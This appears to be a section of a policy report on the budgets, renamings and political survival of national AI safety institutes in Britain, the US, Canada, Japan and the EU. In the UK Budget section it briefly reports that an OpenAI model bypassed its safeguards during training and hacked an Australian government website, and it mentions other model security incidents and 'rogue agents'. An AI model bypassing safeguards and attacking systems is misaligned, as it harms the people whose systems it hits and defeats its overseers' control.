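Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

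The government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its remit, which had originally included bias and other effects of AI on society. But the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office. Kyle nevertheless presented the change as one of emphasis and said the institute's work would stay the same.

Most of the original remit seems to have survived. In a written answer to Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, Clark (2025) still described the institute's purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Three months later, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), another written answer, listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and "risks from autonomous systems". The last matters because people who worry about losing control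 of AI might have expected an institute with "security" in its name to study only human attackers.

The institute's publications also suggest continuity. A December 2025 report by the institute found that AI systems were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. The report also covered people's use of AI for emotional support, which is not ordinarily considered a security topic. In October 2026 the government confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after working with leading developers and the US government, as reported in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

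Staffing provides less evidence. By early 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His appointment fits the new emphasis on security, but one director's background is weak evidence of what the researchers do. It would be better to compare the number of people working on each subject before and after February 2025, but DSIT's R&D plans give neither headcounts nor a breakdown of the budget by subject.

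This makes the relevance share hard to estimate. For someone interested only in catastrophic risks from AI, dropping work on bias would raise the share of the budget that counts, while adding work on fraud and child sexual abuse would lower it. The net effect could be a small increase or a small decrease. The new name doesn't show that the government had stopped funding AI safety, but the whole £66 million should not be counted as spending on catastrophic risk.

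### The October 2026 Budget

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The money is for testing, research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It equals half the institute's planned funding for the four years to 2029/30.

The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, although it gave periods for some other items in the announcement. It promised £23 million over three years to the AI Economics Institute, which studies how AI affects jobs and growth, and set aside £10 million a year for research on how AI will change work. Dividing the £120 million by three or four to get an annual budget for the AI Security Institute would therefore be a guess.

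Whatever the yearly split, holding the institute's budget at £66 million in cash until 2029/30 would have cost £24 million more than the October 2025 plan, and keeping pace with 3 percent inflation would have cost about £44 million more than the plan. If the institute receives all the new money by March 2030, its four-year total will rise to £360 million, well above what it needed to avoid a cut. If the money stretches into the 2030s, the annual increase could be much smaller.

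The same Budget also funded several other bodies. The table lists those whose work is closest to the institute's. The figures come from the Treasury and, for the unit on rogue AI agents, from Professional Security (2026). AI agents are systems that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision.

| Body or programme | £ million | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing models, research, technical standards |
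| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Detecting biological threats, developing countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Defending networks with AI agents |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Investigating and responding to rogue agents |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Studying the effects of AI on jobs and growth |

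The five other bodies received £358 million in total, about three times as much as the institute. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, puts the AI security money at more than £415 million. That total excludes the last two rows of the table, and the institute's share of it is 29 percent. Treating the whole £415 million as the institute's increase would overstate it by a factor of about three and a half.

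Contributions from companies can inflate the totals further. *UK to build £300m AI 'biosecurity lab' to defend against future pandemics* (Paul) gives a total that combines £100 million of public money with up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is credits for using their models, which the laboratory cannot spend on salaries or equipment.

Some of the separate money may still be relevant to AI safety. The unit for rogue agents will deal with the kind of incidents that the institute tries to anticipate with its tests. Another £65 million of the biosecurity initiative is for disease surveillance and countermeasures, which is pandemic preparedness spending whatever the package is called. These sums count towards Britain's spending on each risk, but not towards the institute's budget.

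### Durable support or a response to a scare

The institute has already outlasted the government that created it. Conservative ministers founded it and reported on its progress in their March 2024 Budget. Labour won the election that July, kept the institute, renamed it and then planned four more years of funding. In 2026 a new Labour prime minister took office, and John Healey replaced Rachel Reeves as chancellor. techUK's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), a submission to the Treasury, calls his October Budget the first of a new government. It raised the institute's funding again.

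This is better evidence of durability than a single large announcement. An incoming government can easily drop a project associated with its predecessor, especially one without its own law. The institute had no statutory powers when a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether ministers planned to provide them. Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that the government thought existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The lack of a statute may not matter much for the budget, since Congress often cut the American prevention fund despite its permanent appropriation.

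The new emphasis on security may also have helped, because it linked the institute to a priority that both main parties share. However, a security rationale did not stop the American grants to states and hospitals from shrinking. Business support may be another advantage. techUK had asked the Treasury for more money for the institute, which it considers one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally.

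The size of the increase in October 2026 is harder to explain by steady support alone. A year earlier, DSIT had planned only to maintain the institute's operations. In the months before the Budget, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, links the funding to growing concern about such events.

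According to the report, governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. In Britain, 32 government services went offline for a time. The Treasury announced its AI package two days later, but the PHP flaws are unlikely to have led to the £120 million. Governments usually settle a Budget over weeks or months, and techUK had submitted its request in September. Another part of the package, the Cyber Shield, dates from May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The flaws may have made the announcement more prominent, or helped ministers defend the package's cost.

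The earlier incidents could well have influenced the decision, but the timing alone cannot show whether they did, because other things had also changed since October 2025. There was a new chancellor, and the models had become more capable and probably more expensive to test. The package also included money for British AI companies and chip design, which suggests that ministers were motivated by industrial aims as well as by fear of an attack.

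The two explanations also fit different parts of the budget. The £60 million a year looks like durable support, since ministers planned it before the incidents and it runs to 2030. The £120 million looks more like an American emergency supplemental, in which case the overall record would be steady funding with a temporary increase. This comparison is provisional because the Treasury may intend part of the new money as a permanent increase.

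It is too early to know how much of the increase will last. The next spending review will provide better evidence, because the government will have to decide whether to raise the regular budget above £60 million. If the institute hires permanent researchers with the extra money and the regular budget stays the same, it will face the same problem CDC's overseas offices faced before their Ebola money expired in 2019.

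## The US institute, renamed twice and funded at about $10 million

Congress gave the US institute $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Between June 2025 and October 2026, the government changed the institute's name twice, removed one director after four days and reportedly stopped the publication of its assessments of AI models. The institute's level budget didn't reflect this disruption, just as CDC's level budget in 2026 didn't reflect the loss of more than a quarter of its staff.

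### What the $10 million covers

The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, directs NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on the institute. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given the institute less and still complied.

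A letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups shows that the institute's $10 million is part of the $55 million. Some websites attribute the whole $55 million to the institute, which overstates its budget more than fivefold.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the institute's existing base as $11 million, $1 million above the $10 million figure, without explaining the difference. It also puts all of NIST's AI work at $56 million in 2026, $1 million more than the minimum Congress set. NIST may have added that extra million to the institute, but that is a guess, and rounding or shared overheads could also explain the difference.

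The table lists the figures that appear in discussions of the institute's budget.

| $ million a year | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The institute, fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | Appropriated |
| 11 | The institute's base, by NIST's count | Current funding |
| About 15 | The appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | Reported for 2026 |
| 20 | The institute, fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | In a bill that Congress has not passed |
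| 27 or 28 | The institute in 2027 | Requested by the administration |
| 55 or 56 | All of NIST's AI work in 2026 | Appropriated |
| 100 | The institute's eventual needs | One representative's estimate |

The loan is $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps federal agencies upgrade their computer systems. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes it in the institute's funding. Like an emergency supplemental, the loan will run out, and the institute's funding will fall unless something replaces it.

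Comparisons with Britain probably differ because some count the loan and others don't. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding of the American one and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. At an illustrative rate of $1.33 to the pound, Britain's original £66 million budget for 2025/26 is about $88 million, or nearly six times $15 million. The £60 million planned for 2026/27 is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million. Neither ratio seems to include the £120 million that Britain added in October 2026, which widens the gap.

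NIST has also been slow to spend its AI money. In fiscal year 2025 it received $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million, and it had 81 AI positions but employed the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. The government-wide hiring freeze of early 2025 is a likely cause. NIST expected to commit about $70 million in 2026, including money left over from 2025. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show how much of the delay was at the institute.

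### The request for 2027

In spring 2026 the administration asked Congress to more than double the institute's budget. The budget submission proposes an increase of $16 million, to $27 million. In a presentation that June, NIST (2026) listed the proposed increase as $17 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

The two versions differ because they start from different baselines. The administration wants $73 million for all of NIST's AI work. That is $17 million more than the 2026 figure of $56 million, but $16.1 million more after NIST's adjustment of that figure for rising costs. The presentation appears to use the unadjusted baseline and the submission the adjusted one.

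AI is the only part of NIST whose budget the administration wants to increase. The administration would cut NIST's total budget by 54 percent, from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut is one-off projects that members of Congress added to the 2026 budget, and without them the cut is 28 percent. Quantum research would lose 32 percent of its adjusted 2026 budget and biotechnology 35 percent.

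About $11 million of the institute's increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems, including tests for national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and publishing evaluations, with the stated aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values." A large share of the first sum is probably relevant to catastrophic risk, although some of the testing would compare Chinese models with American ones. The relevant share of the second sum is much harder to judge.

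The request includes 34 new positions, among them AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST counts these as 25 full-time employees in the first year because filling posts takes time. Most of the scientists would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people with these skills could easily earn more at private companies. He supported giving the institute more resources to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty." Even if Congress grants the whole increase, a delivery gap is likely at first.

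Congress had not done so by late November. The fiscal year began on 1 October, and a continuing resolution runs until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Aerospace Corp. tallies $42.6B in US civil space spending*. This kind of stopgap law usually keeps programmes at the previous year's rate. The House Appropriations Committee had approved all twelve of the year's spending bills by the end of October, but the House had passed only three, not including the bill that funds NIST.

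The House committee's version gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million the administration requested. Congress could still fund the institute in full, but only by taking money from another part of those programmes. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own bills. Its draft for NIST and related agencies has the same date, and the accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research among other fields.

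A second stopgap funding bill looked likely by late November, because the White House had already sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted in it, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If the bill passed, the institute would probably start 2027 funded at its old rate.

### H.R. 9363

The executive branch created the institute, and no law requires a later administration to keep it. H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish it in law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

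Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" and put the need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute required. Transformer, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, traces the lower figure to a House rule that limited what the committee could authorize. If they are right, the $20 million reflects a procedural limit more than a judgement about what the institute needs.

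The $20 million is also less than the administration has requested for 2027. An authorization provides no money, so passing the bill would not by itself raise the institute's budget above $10 million. The bill's main benefit would be continuity between administrations. At a hearing in January, Obernolte said it was unhealthy for each new administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk, and Kratsios agreed that Congress should put the institute into law.

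By 17 September the bill had not reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the vote does not happen, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress that month, but this may not hurt the bill's chances, because it has bipartisan support and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have voted for the $100 million amendment.

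### Two changes of name

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new purpose for the institute and its first renaming, from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would also look for foreign influence in other countries' AI systems.

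Some of CAISI's duties had more to do with American industry than with safety. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists two such duties, guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and securing US dominance of international AI standards. Money spent on these would lower the share of the budget relevant to safety.

The decision to remove "safety" from the name came late. A few days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to keep the word. One of its two unnamed sources had seen a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Lutnick had told an audience in May that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, though he ruled out regulation.

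Supporters of the institute treated the change as a reprieve. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described it as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. He wrote it for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for the institute's funding and had a reason to stress continuity. Obernolte later said that the two versions had "many of the same functions." Kratsios, however, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI should focus on standards. The following month, CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

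NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which promotes AI guidelines and standards, also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. The National (2026) reported that NIST wanted the name to reflect new goals, including AI adoption.

We can infer much less about the institute's work from its second renaming than from its first. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI, according to Hindustan Times. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A NIST presentation (2025) had described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats that description almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI."

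H.R. 9363 would change the name once more, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the old initials.

### Directors, testing and publication

In April 2026 the institute hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer, which links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The Associated Press also reported that he lost the post within days, so the dismissal is well supported, but the motive is less certain.

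His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. As of 8 November, the head of NIST was also the institute's acting director.

Testing continued through at least the first of these changes. On 5 May, shortly after Burns left, CAISI announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies.

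Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing these agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. Two unnamed people familiar with CAISI told the publication in July that testing and research were continuing as before.

Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from releasing its model assessments in June 2026. According to the Associated Press, members of Congress asked in August why the reports had suddenly stopped, which supports the claim that publication stopped.

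The Associated Press also wrote, too broadly, that the institute had stopped publishing its research. After the second renaming, NIST announced a CAISSI document on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. On 24 November the agency published draft guidance on measuring "uplift," the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The halt seems to cover findings about particular models, which are the most likely to embarrass a company or complicate a government decision.

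The halt also conflicts with the administration's own budget request. NIST proposed to judge the increase by the number of evaluation reports the institute publishes. Its target for 2027 is eight reports with the new money and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2029. If the halt lasts, the institute could receive $28 million and test more models than ever, yet publish none of these reports.

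### The move towards the White House

On 12 October CNA relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The source was an unnamed White House official. An unnamed Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost his job.

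The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials, who also asked not to be named, said the institute's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts suggest closer White House control, but neither establishes that the three officials had formally changed jobs. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

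Transformer had argued in July, before this move, that CAISI was not under threat but had little influence. Its main evidence was the administration's decision in June to impose export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. CAISI appears to have tested one of them a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. According to Transformer, the decision nevertheless came out of a contest between presidential advisers and business leaders, and the test results had little effect on it.

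An executive order from the same month asked developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review and assigned the design of classified tests to the Treasury and the departments that contain the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Other agencies would be consulted, but the order did not put the institute in charge, although it had already completed more than 40 evaluations.

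Transformer also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their latest models but didn't credit CAISI with finding any. This is weaker evidence, because CAISI does some of its work in classified settings and a company may fix a problem CAISI found without mentioning it publicly.

Supporters of the move to the White House rely on much the same facts. The official who spoke to The Information said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. If officials ignored good test results in June because the people who had them worked too far from decision-makers, moving those people could help. The Associated Press reported a related argument, that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

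The budget request gives this side some support. The administration asked for more than twice the money in the same months that it removed a director and stopped the publication of assessments. The institute was the only part of NIST that would grow under the request, so officials seem to have wanted it larger and under tighter control, rather than weaker.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows risks to privacy and civil rights. Releasing the institute's unpublished assessments would address part of this concern, because outside researchers could check whether the government had acted on its testers' findings.

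There is fairly strong evidence that the institute had little say in June 2026, but almost no evidence either way for the period since October. The move may give three officials a hearing that Fall did not get. It may also leave the institute, which is very small and already has no permanent director, with fewer senior people to run its tests.

Influence that depends on access to particular officials can also disappear quickly. Cairncross lost his job in November, weeks after the report that the three would answer to him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. By then Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three reported vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, so the Commerce Department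 has none of the four top posts. The group has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks and on standards for advanced models, a subject that overlaps with the institute's work.

Congress may also give the most important testing to another agency. A bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced with a Republican colleague on 10 November would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models before release, under rules written by the Commerce Department, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The institute could then lose its place as the government's main tester of advanced AI even if it kept its $10 million or received $28 million.

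## AI safety institutes in Canada, Asia, Australia and the European Union

Canada and Japan both founded AI safety institutes in 2024, and both governments have since promised them more money. Neither promise is clearly a permanent increase. Canada didn't say how many years its latest C$50 million would cover, and Japan's ¥8.8 billion came from a supplementary budget, which adds one-off sums to the regular one. The European Union's AI Office has legal duties, which may protect it from closure but don't guarantee it enough staff.

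| | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2024 | February 2024 |
| Home | Federal industry department | A government technology agency |
| Early funding | C$50 million over five years | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) |
| Latest funding | C$50 million (June 2026), C$2 million (December 2026) | ¥8.8 billion (fiscal 2025 supplementary budget) |
| Staff | No headcount in the department's briefing note | 31 in April 2026, some shared with other bodies |
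| Prime ministers | Trudeau, Carney | Kishida, Ishiba, Takaichi |
| Name | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Newer emphasis | Cyber-defence | Security, testing models directly |

### Canada's five-year commitment

The Canadian institute began with an "initial budget" of C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). If the five years began with the 2024/25 financial year, the money will run out in March 2029. It is too early to know what a Canadian government will do then, since the term is only a little more than half over.

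*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by the industry department, ISED, in June 2026, promises C$50 million to "expand the capabilities" of the institute. It doesn't specify the period the money covers or whether it is additional to the founding C$50 million.

The wording suggests that the institute's funding is additional. The strategy attributes an older C$50 million, for a job-matching website, to the 2025 budget. It also promises to "renew" funding for a programme on AI standards, but doesn't use that word for the institute.

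The table shows why the difference matters. It assumes that the government spreads the founding money evenly over five years from 2024/25 and any new money evenly over five years from 2026/27, though the second period is a guess.

| C$ million a year | 2025/26 | 2026/27 to 2028/29 | 2029/30 to 2030/31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the second C$50 million is new | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| If it restates the founding money | 10 | 10 | 0 |

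In both cases the institute loses C$10 million a year in 2029 unless the government acts first. CDC's overseas offices were approaching the same kind of sudden funding drop in 2019.

BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) lists several AI measures in the federal budget of November 2026 but none for Canada's AI safety institute, though a news summary may leave out small sums. Four weeks later, AI minister Evan Solomon announced C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber-defence. The announcement came days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The timing resembles that of pandemic preparedness funding approved after an outbreak, but officials may have planned the grant before the attack, and it may come from money the government had already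 promised.

Canada is also funding AI safety outside the institute. In September 2026, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Even if Canada paid only a third of that maximum, its share would be twice the institute's founding budget, so tracking only the institute would miss most of the increase.

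The institute's work covers much more than catastrophic risk. By late 2025 it had funded ten short research projects and two longer ones through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and had begun 13 more with the National Research Council, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025). Some of these projects concern autonomous AI agents or methods for evaluating models, while others concern deepfakes, fake evidence in the courts, and AI models that handle minority dialects badly. The share of the budget relevant to catastrophic risk is well below 100 percent, but the note doesn't divide the budget by subject.

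The institute has kept its funding through a change of prime minister and priorities. Justin Trudeau's government founded it while trying to pass an AI law, which lapsed when he suspended Parliament in January 2025. Under his successor, Mark Carney, Solomon decided not to revive the law and pressed companies to adopt AI quickly, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. However, Trudeau and Carney belong to the same party, so this change was easier to survive than the one in Britain in 2024, when a different party took power.

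### Japan's supplementary money

Two years after it was founded, Japan's institute still lacked the means to test advanced models itself. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the institute, Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also held posts at other public research bodies. The office judged that the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations because it lacked people and money. The institute had mainly produced guides for companies, and had recently begun paying outside firms to develop tools. Counting national AI safety institutes would therefore hide the difference in capacity between Japan's and Britain's.

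The plan describes Japan's institute as far smaller than the British and American ones. It had far fewer staff only than the British institute, since the plan's 2024 figure for the US institute is about 30 people. But it had much less money than the US institute. At the plan's exchange rate, its ¥380 million is about $2.5 million, a quarter of what Congress gave the US institute each year.

The ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million) for strengthening the institute is 23 times the earlier sum and nearly six times the US institute's annual appropriation. The money is for testing equipment, computing power, tools for checking Japanese-language output, and research on the safety of robots that work alongside people. Some of it will therefore go to other research bodies and to risks that have little to do with the most advanced models.

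Japan passes a supplementary budget in most years, so this money is weaker evidence of alarm than an American emergency supplemental. It could still lead to a funding cliff. In December 2025, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party recognized this risk and asked for stable operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry. Four months later, the Cabinet Office still listed stable funding as something to examine.

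Japan's staffing plans are also less firm than the headline target suggests. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for an institute of about 200 people, the same size as Britain's. The Cabinet Office's roadmap provides for 60 within about a year and 100 by fiscal 2028, but gives no date for 200. To expand the institute faster, the government planned to borrow 13 officials from ministries for one or two years each. When they return, the institute will have to replace them even if its budget is unchanged.

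Political support has grown so far. Fumio Kishida ordered the institute's creation, and Takaichi, two prime ministers later, ordered its expansion. Both come from the same party, as did their counterparts in Canada. The institute still used its original name in a July 2026 overview (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

Part of the institute's appeal may be that it doesn't threaten industry. It has no power to fine companies or approve products, and it supports a policy of encouraging adoption, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. The Cabinet Office describes its purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The roadmap includes tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but it lists these risks alongside deepfakes and copyright infringement.

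### South Korea, Singapore and Australia

South Korea and Singapore placed their institutes inside existing research organisations. South Korea's opened in November 2024 at a state electronics research institute. Singapore gave the role that year to the Digital Trust Centre, run by Nanyang Technological University. Japan's Cabinet Office groups both countries with Canada as governments that rely on the research community and open-source tools. It contrasts them with Britain and the United States, which build testing capacity inside the government.

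This arrangement makes budgets harder to interpret. A host may pay for offices, computers and some salaries, so the institute's own budget can understate its resources. If a government renames an existing centre that already spent some of its money on similar work, counting the centre's whole budget as new AI safety spending would exaggerate the increase. A host can also move researchers to other projects without any public decision to cut the institute.

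Australia was a founding member of the international network in November 2024, but its government did not announce its own institute until a year later, so a list of international partners is not a reliable count of institutes.

### The EU AI Office and its legal duties

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in January 2024. The office carries out duties the Commission has under the AI Act, which became law that summer. It supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and can demand information from them and evaluate their models. As passed in 2024, the Act also allowed the Commission to fine these companies from August 2026.

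These duties should make the office harder to close than an institute created by an announcement. A British minister could close the AI Security Institute without passing a law. To remove the AI Office's main duties, the Commission would have to propose an amendment and get the European Parliament and the member governments to approve it. Neglect short of closure would also be easier to notice, because outsiders could compare the office's work with what the Act requires.

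Staff and money are much less protected. The 2024 Act set no budget or minimum number of staff for the AI Office. It required member states to give their own supervisory authorities adequate money and people, but for the AI Office it required only that the Commission develop expertise through it. The Commission could formally meet its duties with too few engineers to examine a difficult model properly.

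Legislators can also change the duties. In November 2025 the Commission announced that it would delay the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. National authorities do most of the supervision under these rules, so the delay does not reduce the office's work on general-purpose models. But it shows that parts of the Act can lose political support within two years of its passage.

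The United States has had a similar experience. The Prevention and Public Health Fund survived but did not receive all its planned money, and the 2026 staffing requirement did not quickly rebuild CDC. The EU has one advantage, which is that the Commission both proposes the annual budget and enforces the Act, so it is less likely to underfund a programme that another branch of government imposed on it.

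A legal mandate therefore probably protects the AI Office's existence better than its capacity. This conclusion rests on the design of the law and on American precedents, not on a record of the office's spending. A better test will come after 2027, when the EU's current seven-year spending ceilings expire. If the number of technical staff working on general-purpose models does not fall then, while the number of models grows, the mandate may be helping to protect capacity.

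### The international network's new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes did.

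The new name emphasizes technical work, much of which was already under way. Britain and Singapore had led joint tests of how models behave in different languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Canada and Australia had led research on AI-generated content. The name also suits the membership, which never consisted only of institutes. The EU's member is an office with regulatory duties.

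The renaming is poor evidence about funding. Japan approved its ¥8.8 billion around the same time, and Canada promised its second C$50 million about six months later. Both countries kept "safety" in the names of their institutes.

### Closures and cuts so far

No government had closed the British, American, Canadian or Japanese institute by early December 2026. Of the four countries, only Britain is known to have planned a cut in cash terms, and the money it added in October will probably exceed the cut. The US institute's appropriation stayed level. These findings cannot be extended to budgets in South Korea, Singapore or Australia, or to the EU's AI Office.

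It also covers a short and unusual period. Canada's initial funding has more than two years left, and Japan only recently received its largest sum, so neither government has yet had to decide what to do when the money runs out. AI was also prominent in the news for much of 2026, so cuts were unlikely that year.

The first few years of funding can be misleading. In fiscal year 2005, American grants for state and local preparedness were only 2 percent below their 2002 level in cash terms, but most of the decline came later.

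## Whether AI safety budgets follow the pandemic pattern

AI safety institutes have so far changed their purpose more than they have lost funding. Their records are too short to show whether the funding will last. But researchers explain governments' neglect of preparedness in two ways, by public attention and by what voters reward. Both explanations can be tested against the next few AI budgets.

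### The cases side by side

The table compares the pandemic and AI cases. An empty cell means that the record is too short.

| Case | Surge | Increase left after three to five years | Did the work stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, 2001: US state and local grants | At least twelvefold | About 70% in cash, 60% in real terms | Partly: new capabilities lasted, but departments lost staff |
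| SARS, 2003: US budget | None measurable | Nothing to retain | Not applicable |
| H5N1 influenza, 2005: US health department | About thirtyfold | About 12% | Partly: the planning helped in 2009 |
| Ebola, 2014: CDC health security abroad | About threefold | About 40% in the regular budget by 2019 | Mostly: CDC did not withdraw to ten countries |
| COVID-19: CDC core budget | 21% | Nearly all in cash, little in real terms | No: CDC lost over a quarter of its staff |
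| UK institute, 2023 | New body, £66 million in 2025/26 | | Mostly: less on bias, more on crime |
| US institute, 2023 | New body, $10 million a year | | Partly: testing continued, but publication of model assessments stopped |
| Canadian institute, 2024 | New body, about C$10 million a year | | So far, with more on cyber-defence |
| Japanese institute, 2024 | New body, ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion | | Expanding from guidance to testing |

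The British and American institutes turned three in November 2026, but neither has a settled budget for the period that follows.

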